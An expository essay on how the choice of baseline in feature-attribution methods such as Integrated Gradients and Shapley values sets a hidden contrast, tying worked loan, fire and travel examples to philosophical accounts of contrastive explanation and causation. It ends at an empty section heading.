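# Attribution Baselines as Hidden Contrasts in Audits of AI Model Decisions

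## Attribution baselines and contrastive why-questions

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. For example, a bank's model might take in an applicant's income, savings and other details and return a number. A feature attribution divides that number among the details, giving each a score for its share in the result. The methods calculate these scores by comparing the actual application with a reference application, called the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the scores, sometimes a lot, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

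Philosophers of explanation noticed something similar about the word "why" long before such models existed. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind, and an answer that works for one alternative can be useless for another. Together, the two observations raise a problem for anyone who inspects AI systems, because a baseline that the software fills in by default may also determine which question the scores can be used to answer, without anyone having chosen that question.

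### How a baseline turns an output into scores

A model here is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x_1, …, x_n) and returns a single number, the output f(x). Each position in the list is a feature, such as an income, the brightness of one pixel, or a piece of a word in numerical form. If the model sorts inputs into classes, f(x) measures how strongly it favours the class under study. An attribution for x is a list of scores, one per feature.

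The gradient of f for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay put. Reading off the gradient at the applicant's own position looks like the obvious way to score features, but it goes wrong easily. Suppose the output rises with income up to some ceiling and then flattens. A high earner sits on the flat part, where the gradient for income is zero, although income carried the applicant most of the way up. Integrated Gradients gets round this by adding up the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the score of feature i as

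IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + a(x − x')) da

Here a runs from 0 to 1. The point x' + a(x − x') is the baseline at a = 0, the input at a = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average gradient for the feature along the line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the feature's change from its baseline value to its input value. The method needs a model with gradients, which rules out some common kinds, such as ensembles of decision trees.

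Suppose a linear model computes f = 2(income) + savings, with both measured in tens of thousands of dollars. For an applicant with an income of $30,000 and savings of $20,000, x = (3, 2) and the output is 8. The gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings at every point, so the average gradients are also 2 and 1. From the baseline (0, 0), income scores 3 × 2 = 6 and savings scores 2 × 1 = 2. From the baseline (1, 1), income differs by only 2 and savings by only 1, so income scores 2 × 2 = 4 and savings scores 1 × 1 = 1.

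The scores 6 and 2 add up to 8, which is the applicant's output minus the output at (0, 0). The scores 4 and 1 add up to 5, which is 8 minus the output of 3 at (1, 1). In both cases, the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness, though Sundararajan and Najmi use the game theorists' word, "efficiency". For Integrated Gradients, it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slope along a line gives its total change. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't help in choosing a baseline because it holds for every baseline.

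The Shapley value arrives at the same total by a different procedure. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who ran it up. In the version that matters here, the features are the players. Start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to their actual values, and note how much the output changes at each switch. Then do the same for every possible order and average the changes for each feature. Partway through, the model receives a composite input, with some values from the actual applicant and the rest from the baseline. As a formula:

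s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The term v(S) is the output for the composite input with actual values for the features in S and baseline values for all others. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Completeness holds here too, because the steps in any one order add up to f(x) − f(x').

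For the linear loan model, the order makes no difference, and the Shapley values match Integrated Gradients at (6, 2) from one baseline and (4, 1) from the other. The two methods can differ when features interact. For example, if the output is income squared times savings, the applicant at (3, 2) gets 18 and the baseline (0, 0) gets 0. Switching income first changes nothing, because an applicant with an income of 3 and no savings still gets 0, and switching savings then adds all 18. In the reverse order, switching income adds all 18. The Shapley values average the two orders, giving 9 to each feature. Integrated Gradients, on the same model with the same baseline, gives 12 to income and 6 to savings, because for a product of powers measured from zero it divides the total in proportion to the exponents. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness because each sums to 18, the difference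 between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

The Shapley value is popular largely because of a theorem that it is the only method with a certain set of attractive properties. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S, and researchers define it in many ways. Some retrain the model without the features outside S, some average over the data, and some substitute baseline values. The resulting attributions differ widely, so Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models.

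An analyst can replace the single baseline with a reference distribution, which is a weighted set of baselines such as a sample of past applicants. The analyst computes the scores from each baseline and takes their weighted average. Completeness then holds with the average output over the distribution in place of f(x'). With half the weight on (0, 0) and half on (1, 1), the applicant in the linear example scores 5 for income and 1.5 for savings. These sum to 6.5, which is 8 minus the average baseline output of 1.5. A reference distribution avoids relying on a single comparison, but averaging can hide scores that cancel out. If half of the past applicants have an income of 2 and half an income of 4, an applicant with an income of 3 scores +2 for income against the first half and −2 against the second. The average income score is zero, even though the model gives income twice the weight of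 savings.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that every additive attribution needs a reference point, whether or not the user states it. Common choices on their list are a row of zeros (used in many gradient implementations), the population average, a random draw from the training data, and a baseline made to suit the material, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence. The row of zeros deserves some suspicion. In the loan model it represents a person with no income and no savings, which is at least a definite comparison, but for other features zero means very little. Sundararajan and Najmi want an attribution to be the same whether a model takes temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and it will be if the user converts the baseline along with the input. A default baseline stays at zero in both units, but 0°C is the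 freezing point of water and 0°F is about −18°C, so changing the unit changes the comparison.

### Why this rather than that

In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the foil. The same fact can need different explanations when the foil changes. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which the fact is that leaves turn yellow in November. An explanation of why they turn yellow in November rather than in January will be about shortening days and falling temperatures, while an explanation of why they turn yellow rather than blue will be about the pigments in a leaf.

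Fred Dretske drew attention to the linguistic side of this in his 1972 paper "Contrastive Statements". His examples, which Roche and Roche retell in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, depend on which word a speaker stresses. In one, Clyde is a contented bachelor who will inherit a great deal of money if he is married by thirty. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months of every year abroad on excavations. Qualifying for the inheritance is the reason Clyde *married* Bertha, but not the reason he married *Bertha*, whom he chose because she would hardly disturb his bachelor life. Dretske held that stress makes no difference to the meaning of the plain sentence "Clyde married Bertha", but does make a difference when that sentence is part of a larger one about reasons or causes. In another of his cases, Clyde lends Alex $300 because he believes that Alex needs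 that much. This belief explains why the sum was $300 rather than $500, but does much less to explain why the lender was Clyde.

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, turned this sort of observation into a theory of why-questions. He starts from an example that he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson: why did Adam eat the apple? The question may be why Adam ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first.

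Van Fraassen analyzes a why-question as having three parts. The topic, P, is the proposition for which the questioner wants a reason, here that Adam ate the apple. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing may count as a reason. For example, someone who takes "Why does blood circulate through the body?" as a question about mechanism will answer that the heart pumps it, while someone who takes it as a question about function will answer that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Anyone who answers "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" is committed to saying that P and A are true, that everything else in X is false, and that A is relevant in the way R requires. Usually the wording of the question states none of this, and the people in the conversation know, or think they know, which alternatives they mean.

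It follows that a why-question can fail to arise. For example, nobody can sensibly ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease that both of them have. A fact may also have an explanation relative to one contrast class but not another. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a late complication that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. When a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, the answer is that he had syphilis and never received treatment. But if the question comes up after a discussion reveals that every member of his country club also had untreated syphilis, it becomes a question about why he has paresis and the other members don't. That question has no answer, even though the facts about the son are the same.

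Perhaps the most useful of van Fraassen's examples for an auditor is one he borrows from Norwood Russell Hanson. A man dies in a road accident. The physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, the barrister to a negligent driver, the carriage-builder to defective brakes, and the civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen says that in a certain sense these do not combine into a full explanation. The planner holds the bad brakes fixed and considers the corner without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and considers better brakes, and nobody can do both at once.

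Van Fraassen did not think this makes explanation a matter of taste, since on his account science supplies the factors that could be relevant and the context only selects among them. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that his formal theory has no adequate way of restricting the relevance relation, R. The objection has some force, because R is whatever the context supplies. Van Fraassen himself made clear that a well-chosen contrast class does not make an answer good. Hannson had proposed that a good answer makes the topic more probable than the average member of its contrast class. By that test, "he took vitamin C" explains why a patient recovered from a cold rather than stayed ill, because recovery is nearly certain after taking vitamin C, even though it is nearly certain without it too.

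Alan Garfinkel reached much the same view of why-questions at about the same time, and his best-known example is a joke. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that is where the money is." (The real Sutton denied saying this, according to The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Sutton, Willie*.) Gijsbers (2017) explains Garfinkel's point in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than leading a morally good life, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places. His reply isn't false, but it assumes that he will rob something, which is what the priest was asking about.

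Morgan and Patomäki (2017), in *Contrast explanation in economics*, describe Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* as an attack on explaining social outcomes through the traits of individuals. Suppose a teacher grades a class to a fixed distribution. A student's intelligence may explain why that student rather than a classmate got the top mark, but it cannot explain why there are so few top marks, because the grading rule sets their number. Garfinkel thought that explanations of income inequality often make the same mistake, explaining differences between individuals instead of the overall distribution. He thought this had a political effect, because people who only compare individuals praise or blame those individuals and overlook the rule. An explanation can therefore favour somebody through its choice of foil alone, even if every statement in it is true.

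Philosophers still argue over whether all explanation is contrastive. Some hold that a person can want to know what makes a copper flame green without having another color in mind. The usual reply is that the hidden foil is the flame's not being green, but Shan finds this unsatisfactory. Gijsbers gives the example of a man who is sticking a knife into his own hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. His answer might explain why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself. Gijsbers treats contrastive explanations as fragments of a complete explanation that nobody ever gives in full. For attributions, the dispute can stay open, because the formulas above contain the term x' and yield no scores until somebody supplies a value for it.

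### What auditors do with attributions

The people who audit a model's decisions may work for the company that built it, a regulator, or an outside firm or research group. With a loan model, they may want to know how much each feature counted in the decision on one applicant, which is the use Sundararajan and Najmi give when they introduce attribution. With a language model, they may want to know which parts of a prompt contributed to a worrying answer. Auditors may also test for a forbidden influence. If a feature such as sex should play no role in the model, they check whether its attribution score is zero.

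Even that simple test depends on how the method treats absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a small case with two features, u and w, and a model whose output is w squared, so u has no effect. In their data, nearly every case has u = 1 and w equal to 1 or 2, but very rarely both are 5. One version of the Shapley value fills in an absent feature by averaging over the cases that share the known ones. For a case at (5, 5), where the output is 25, knowing that u is 5 implies that w is 5 too, so knowing u alone raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. This method therefore gives u half the credit, a score of about 11. With a single baseline, u scores zero, because switching u from its baseline value to its actual one never changes the output.

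The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, and the fitted model used only three of the features. The averaging version gave the other seven non-zero scores, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. An auditor who relied on the averaging version could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it does not contain. But an auditor who suspects that income is standing in for something else may care a great deal about which features are correlated in the data. Both auditors could describe their question as one about "influence", although they are asking different things.

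The choice of a single baseline can also be disputed. Suppose the bank in the linear loan model lends to anyone with an output of 9 or more, so it rejects the applicant at (3, 2), whose output is 8. The bank's reviewer picks as baseline a typical successful applicant at (4, 1), whose output is 9. Income then scores −2 and savings +1, so the reviewer reports that low income caused the rejection and that savings counted in the applicant's favour. The applicant's lawyer picks a neighbour at (3, 3), who also has an output of 9 and got the loan. Income now scores 0 and savings −1, so the lawyer reports that savings were the only problem. Both sets of scores add up to −1, as completeness requires, and neither side has made an arithmetic mistake. The formulas cannot settle the dispute, because the baseline is one of their inputs. That leaves open what the comparison should be and who should choose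 it.

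## How the baseline fixes what an attribution claims

In the loan dispute, the bank's reviewer and the applicant's lawyer reached different conclusions because they compared the applicant with different people. Stating the comparison in each conclusion makes it easier to see what each of them could properly conclude. In *Causal Contextualism*, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that causal claims in general depend on such comparisons, and his way of writing them out fits attributions closely, though not perfectly.

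### Contrasts for the cause and for the effect

Philosophers usually treat causation as a relation between two things, a cause and an effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), they assume this more often than they defend it. The entry describes several rival views. One, inspired by van Fraassen's work on why-questions, adds a contrast to the effect, so that c causes e rather than e*. Another, based on Christopher Hitchcock's work on probabilistic causation, adds a contrast to the cause, so that c rather than c* causes e. Schaffer adds both. Weber and De Bal quote his 2005 formula in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (2015) as "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are non-empty sets of alternatives. He writes c* and e* when there is only one alternative.

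Schaffer's best example is a railway switch with three settings. On "broken" the train derails, on "local" it arrives slowly, and on "express" it arrives quickly. Suppose somebody sets the switch to local. Whether this causes the passengers to arrive depends on the alternative. Setting the switch to local rather than broken causes them to arrive, but the choice of local rather than express only causes them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, since they would have arrived either way. As a rough test, Schaffer asks whether the alternative effect e* would have occurred if the alternative cause c* had. By this test, setting the switch to local rather than broken does not cause a slow arrival rather than a quick one, because the passengers would not have arrived quickly on broken.

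Each of the four parts has a counterpart in an attribution. The table uses the linear loan model, f = 2(income) + savings, with the applicant at (3, 2) and the baseline at (1, 1).

| Part of the causal claim | Counterpart in an attribution | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| c, the cause | the feature values of the actual input | income 3, savings 2 |
| c*, the contrast on the cause side | the feature values of the baseline | income 1, savings 1 |
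| e, the effect | the output at the actual input | 8 |
| e*, the contrast on the effect side | the output at the baseline, or another class's score | 3 |

The scores from this baseline, 4 for income and 1 for savings, roughly support the claim that an income of 3 rather than 1, together with savings of 2 rather than 1, caused the model to return 8 rather than 3, and that income accounts for 4 of the 5 points. This claim is about the model's calculation, not the applicant's life. The analyst changes one number and leaves the other alone, but a real rise in income would probably change a person's savings too. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

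The baseline gives every feature an alternative at once, so strictly speaking it fits a variant of Schaffer's view better than the four-part form. In that variant, every event under consideration has its own contrast, not just the cause and effect. Schaffer says he would be equally happy with the variant.

Van Fraassen's contrast class fits less directly, because its members are outcomes, such as Adam eating the apple or handing it back to Eve. A baseline is an input, and it supplies an outcome only through the model's output for that input, so many baselines can share one outcome. The reviewer's successful applicant at (4, 1) and the lawyer's neighbour at (3, 3) both have an output of 9, so the reviewer and the lawyer were both explaining why the output was 8 rather than 9. They differed only on the cause side, in their choice of baseline. Stating the foil more carefully would not have helped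 them, because "why rejected rather than accepted?" is compatible with either baseline.

The analyst also sets the effect side of the contrast by choosing which output to attribute. Attributing the score of a single class doesn't compare that class with a rival. Suppose the bank's model also computes a score for referring the case to a human, equal to income plus savings, and takes whichever action scores higher. The applicant at (3, 2) gets 8 for approval and 5 for referral. From the baseline (0, 0), savings contributes 2 to both scores. If the analyst attributes the difference between the scores instead, income gets 3 and savings gets 0. Savings helps explain why the approval score is high, but not why approval beat referral. With a language model, the rival could be another word the model might have produced.

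### What makes a difference between fact and foil

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A contrastive question asks only for information that would not also have applied to the histories of the alternatives, had one of them happened. Lewis's example is the question of why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. It would be wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, since that liking would also have been part of the history of a trip to any of the others.

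Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives a counterexample to Lewis's test. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, since both had invited him.

Lipton's own proposal, which he elsewhere named the Difference Condition, requires an actual difference between the two cases. To explain why P rather than Q, one must name a cause of P with no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. The Monash invitation meets this condition only if Oxford sent no invitation. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one possible cause the two cases don't share.

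Attribution methods build in a version of this condition. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its score is zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient term by (x_i − x'_i), which is zero in this case. With the Shapley value and a single baseline, switching the feature from its baseline value to its actual value changes nothing, so every term in the average is zero.

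A crude model of Lewis's travel plans illustrates the condition. It scores each destination as 2(invited) + friends, where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Monash, where Lewis has both an invitation and friends, scores 3. Oxford, where he has friends but no invitation, scores 1. With Monash as the input and Oxford as the baseline, the invitation gets an attribution of 2 and friends get 0. If Oxford had also invited him, the two destinations would have the same feature values, and both attributions would be 0. That seems right, because the model would then leave out whatever decided his choice.

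Lipton admitted that he had no general account of which events correspond. The fact that Cambridge didn't invite Lewis, for example, isn't enough to make the Monash invitation explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In a table of applicants, the method follows the convention that values in the same column correspond, so it compares income with income. Two sentences of different lengths have no such columns. Lipton also noted that his condition works smoothly only when fact and foil belong to two actual cases, such as two patients, one of whom fell ill. A baseline taken from a past applicant meets that requirement, but a row of zeros usually describes no actual person, even though the model still returns an output for it.

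### The fire and its two causes

A model that multiplies two features shows most clearly what a baseline does. Let x₁ be 1 if a forest has oxygen and x₂ be 1 if lightning strikes, and let f = x₁·x₂ be 1 if there is a fire. The actual input is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), with neither oxygen nor lightning present. The straight line from baseline to input passes through the points (a, a) as a runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals a along this line and averages 1/2. Since x₁ changes by 1, oxygen scores 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The calculation for lightning is identical, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). The Shapley values are also (1/2, 1/2), because the first feature the analyst switches on adds nothing, the second adds 1, and each feature comes second in half of the orders.

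The baseline (1, 0) has oxygen but no lightning. The line passes through the points (1, a). Oxygen doesn't change, so it scores 0. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 1 along the whole line, so lightning scores 1. The attribution is (0, 1), which again matches the Shapley values. With (0, 1) as the baseline, the scores swap and the attribution is (1, 0).

In Schaffer's discussion of the same fire, forest rangers name the lightning as its cause and treat the oxygen as a mere condition. Hilary Putnam imagined Venusians who land on Earth, see a forest fire, and blame the oxygen-saturated atmosphere. Schaffer explains that the rangers have no alternative to oxygen in mind, whereas the Venusians do. The baseline (1, 0) reproduces the rangers' verdict, and (0, 1) reproduces the Venusians'. A program that fills in zeros gives half the credit to the lightning and half to the oxygen, which matches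 neither verdict. All three baselines have an output of 0, so the effect-side contrast is always fire rather than no fire, and the scores differ only because of the cause-side contrast.

### Where the mapping fails

Schaffer's form includes only the actual case and its alternatives, but attributions also depend on composite inputs, which take some feature values from the actual case and the rest from the baseline. For example, the models f = x₁·x₂ and g = x₁ have the same output at the input (1, 1), which is the fact, and the same output at the baseline (0, 0), which is the foil. Their Shapley values still differ, with (1/2, 1/2) for f and (1, 0) for g, because f returns 0 and g returns 1 at the composite input (1, 0). Using composite inputs isn't a mistake, since there would be no way to divide the total among the features without them, but they aren't part of the contrastive question. With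 ten features that all differ between input and baseline, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations are neither fact nor foil.

Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the path, so stating the baseline is not enough to fix them. Suppose an analyst goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂, instead of following the straight line. While x₁ rises, x₂ is still 0 and the output doesn't change. All of the increase then comes from x₂, and the attribution is (0, 1). The straight line from the baseline (1, 0) gives the same scores, so changing the path here has the same effect as changing the baseline. Researchers do use other paths. Sarpong and Commey mention adaptive paths, paths through blurred versions of an image, and paths produced by a generative model.

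A baseline may also fail to supply the foil the questioner wants. Weber and De Bal give an example from genetics, in which guinea pigs with the gene pairs BB and Bb are black and those with bb are white. Having BB causes a guinea pig to be black when the alternative is bb, but not when the alternative is Bb, because the animal would have been black anyway.

The bank in the loan example approves outputs of 9 or more, so it would reject both the applicant, whose output is 8, and the baseline at (1, 1), whose output is 3. The scores of 4 and 1 correctly divide the difference between 3 and 8, but they can't explain why the bank rejected the applicant rather than accepting them. Both scores are positive, even though the applicant was rejected because their output was too low.

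Attributing the decision itself, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, does not reliably expose the problem. Suppose the baseline is at (4, 0), where the output is 8, another rejection. Combining the baseline's income with the actual applicant's savings gives a composite applicant at (4, 2), which the model approves with an output of 10. The other composite, at (3, 0), gets 6 and is rejected. Averaging over both orders gives a Shapley value of −1/2 for income and +1/2 for savings. These sum to zero, as completeness requires when the decisions match. But a reader who saw only the −1/2 might conclude that low income explained the rejection, even though the baseline applicant had a higher income and was also rejected, and the only approval went to a composite who never applied.

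Averaging over several baselines raises a different difficulty, because a feature's average score can be positive even when the feature fails to explain one of the contrasts. When Lewis explains why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, his answer has to explain why he chose Melbourne over each of them. In the travel model, suppose that he has friends in every city and that Oxford also invites him, but Uppsala and Wellington don't. The invitation scores 0 against Oxford and 2 against each of the others, so its average is 4/3, even though it doesn't explain why he didn't go to Oxford.

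In the fire example, if the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get half the weight, their attributions of (0, 1) and (1, 0) average to (1/2, 1/2), the same result as from the single baseline (0, 0). The scores are therefore the same whether the analyst made one comparison in which the two factors shared the credit or two comparisons in which a different factor took all of it. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, accepts contrasts for both cause and effect but argues that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause stand in the right relation to the alternatives to the effect. Lightning is not uniform here, since it makes the difference against (1, 0) and none against (0, 1), so on Northcott's view the 1/2 does not measure a well-defined causal claim.

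The last mismatch is that scores have sizes and signs, whereas Schaffer's claims are true or false. From (0, 0), oxygen gets 1/2 because the rule for sharing credit divides it between the two factors, not because the fire half depended on oxygen. Removing either factor would have prevented the fire. Lewis describes the causes of a car crash in the same way, as acting jointly, with the crash depending on each of them.

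Lipton left open what an explanation should contain when fact and foil differ in several ways, some of them working against each other. Attribution methods give each difference a signed number and add the numbers up, but this can conceal opposing effects. For example, a drug might raise a patient's blood pressure by one point when taken alone and lower it by one point when taken with a second drug, where the second drug does nothing by itself. A model of this is f = x₁(1 − 2x₂). For a patient on both drugs and a baseline patient on neither, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give the first drug 0 and the second drug −1. Yet if the patient stopped taking only the first drug, the output would go from −1 to 0. A feature always scores zero if it has the same value in the input and the baseline, but it can also score zero when the values differ and the feature affects the output.

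### If causation has only two places

Many philosophers think that causation itself involves no contrasts of this kind. According to causal invariantism, lightning and oxygen both caused the fire, and speakers mention whichever is relevant to the conversation, so the ranger who says that oxygen caused the fire has said something true but unhelpful.

Schaffer replies that irrelevant truths strike people as pointless rather than false. When a madman in Kierkegaard's story keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!", nobody is tempted to deny it. But people do deny that setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive, and rangers do deny that oxygen caused the fire. Adding a clarification hardly helps, as in "The oxygen caused the fire, but I don't mean that the lightning played no role." Schaffer calls these arguments a prima facie case and does not claim that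 they are decisive.

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, answer him case by case. They think the railway example changes the facts as well as the conversation. If the switch was on "broken" and somebody moved it to "local", the move caused the passengers to arrive, whatever anyone is discussing. If "broken" was never a serious possibility, the move arguably didn't cause their arrival. The rangers may refuse to call oxygen *the* cause, but Montminy and Russo doubt that they would deny it was *a* cause.

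In their strongest example, an assassin considers putting 10 mg of poison in a victim's coffee but puts in 5 mg, and the victim dies. Suppose that 10 mg is the only alternative under discussion and that everyone knows either dose would have killed. On Schaffer's account, it should then be true to say that putting 5 mg in the coffee was not a cause of the death, because using 5 mg rather than 10 mg made no difference to whether the victim survived. Hardly anyone would say that, and they seem right not to. The example applies directly to attributions. If the output is 1 for death and 0 for survival, the dose scores 0 from a baseline of 10 mg and 1 from a baseline of no poison. The zero is calculated correctly, but an auditor who reported it as "the poison played no part" would be badly wrong.

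Montminy and Russo accept that causes make a difference. On their definition, c causes e roughly when both events occur and some relevant alternative to c would have led to something significantly different from e. The circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant, so nobody has to have one in mind. These circumstances include norms, so they can avoid blaming the Queen of England for failing to water somebody's flowers. The word "significantly" excludes trivial influences, such as the pull of a distant planet on a rock that breaks a bottle. They set aside cases in which several causes are each enough for the effect.

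An auditor can apply this definition to a model without choosing a single baseline. When a baseline differs from the input in only one feature, both methods attribute the whole difference in output to that feature. So the auditor can vary income alone across all the relevant values and check whether any of them changes the output significantly. If one does, income was a cause on the two-place view. This test can establish whether income was a cause, but it can't produce scores such as 4 and 1, which require a definite baseline.

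The disagreement may be less deep than it looks. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that the literature has confused two concepts, one that covers causes whether or not anyone cares about them and one that reflects what speakers find relevant. In *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, Céspedes and Baumann (2022) defend contrastive causation but hold that their account of how causal claims depend on context is also compatible with the two-place view.

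Shan surveys a parallel argument about explanation. Gijsbers holds that the dispute between contrastive and non-contrastive accounts is only linguistic, because each describes a different aspect of the same explanations. Shan finds this promising but wonders what use the distinction would then be, since the explanations people actually give often involve more than one contrast.

One proposal in Shan's survey treats "why P rather than Q?" as "why P, given that either P or Q?", which makes the foil part of the background. Similarly, an audit of the fire could present (1, 0) as the case for comparison, or it could list "oxygen was present" among its assumptions and ask what the lightning added. The scores are (0, 1) either way, and the reader needs to know that oxygen was taken as given to interpret them.

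The product x₁·x₂ therefore gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) from one baseline and (0, 1) from another, whether causation is a two-place or a four-place relation. But which view is correct does affect what an auditor may say about these numbers. If Schaffer is right, the zero for oxygen supports denying that oxygen caused the fire, provided that the denial mentions the contrast. If Montminy and Russo are right, oxygen was a cause of the fire regardless of the contrast, and the zero means only that this baseline also contained oxygen.

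Their definition still needs a list of relevant alternatives. Montminy and Russo hold that the complete elimination of an event is always one of them. Elimination is easy to specify for the poison, because the assassin could have left the coffee alone. It is harder to specify for an income or a pixel, because the model needs some number in that position and zero is a value like any other.

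## The view that a baseline should represent missing information

A model needs a number for every feature, but a common view is that some inputs can still represent missing information because they carry none. On this view, comparing the actual input with one of these inputs shows what the actual input's features add.

### The case for an empty input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the main argument for this view in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. An attribution needs the same comparison, so its baseline should represent the absence of the cause. Sundararajan et al. think most networks have a natural baseline, an input for which the prediction is neutral. For an object recognition network, they choose an all-black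 image.

They ask two things of a baseline. The first is that its output should be close to zero. By completeness, the scores then add up to roughly f(x), so a reader can treat them as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. For example, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, they found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%. Percentages like these make sense only if the baseline's output is negligible.

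The second requirement is that the baseline should contain no signal. A low output doesn't guarantee this, because tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could reduce the network's score for "elephant" to zero. If an analyst used the altered photograph as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, traces of the microscope could appear in the attribution. An image of random noise would also lack signal, but Sundararajan and colleagues find that a black image can give cleaner edges.

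Language models turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual empty input is an embedding of all zeros, which no word has. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They used it to examine a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" correctly pushed the network towards a number, but the name "charles" pushed it towards yes or no. They found this error, which an auditor would want to know about, without discussing foils. Another possible baseline for text is the padding token, a filler symbol that software adds to short texts to make them as long as the others.

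A blurred copy of an image removes detail but keeps the rough layout. The average of a dataset is useful where a value of zero is impossible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on models of physical systems, recommends its mean baseline for quantities such as density and permeability. An average can also stop an arbitrary choice of coding from changing the scores. Suppose a linear model adds 4 points for women. One programmer codes women as 1 and men as 0, while another reverses the codes and adjusts the model to keep every prediction the same. From a baseline of zero, a woman's gender scores 4 under the first coding and 0 under the second. If half the people in the data are women, the mean baseline is 0.5 and her gender scores 2 under both. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes this point about mean baselines, but also warns that a neutral, uninformative baseline may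 not exist.

### Neutral outputs

Other researchers look for neutrality in the model's output. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which is about a basic type of neural network, calls an output neutral if it is the threshold someone uses to make a decision. By this definition, the bank's reviewer and the applicant's lawyer both chose neutral baselines, since both baselines give an output of 9, the loan threshold. They still disagreed. The paper recognizes that infinitely many inputs can share the neutral output, and narrows the choice with a condition meant to keep differences between the features' distributions from biasing the scores.

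An empty input need not have a neutral output either. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example F(x) = x + 1, which returns 1 when x is 0. Their second example, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, returns zero at 1, 2 and 3. Choosing one of these as the baseline wouldn't bias the attribution, as they worry it would, because the function has only one feature. Completeness gives that feature the whole difference in output, which is the same for all three baselines. The choice can change the attribution when there are two or more features, as in the loan dispute.

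*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives the most developed version of this view. For a model that predicts a number, the neutral prediction is the average outcome, which is the best constant guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. Hentschel uses real inputs whose outputs are close to that value as baselines and averages the resulting attributions. The average input isn't always a suitable baseline, because its output can differ from the average output. In one of Hentschel's examples, f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ and both features average zero. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input is 1.

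Hentschel also compared baselines on a network that classifies small images of handwritten digits. Averaged over 540 test images, the pixel scores from the neutral inputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with those from the mean image, but only about 0.75 with those from a black image. So an input that looks empty to a person can give quite different results from inputs that the model treats as neutral. The close agreement with the mean image was partly a product of averaging, since the two kinds of baseline gave the same most important pixel in only 59% of individual images.

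### Black pixels that matter

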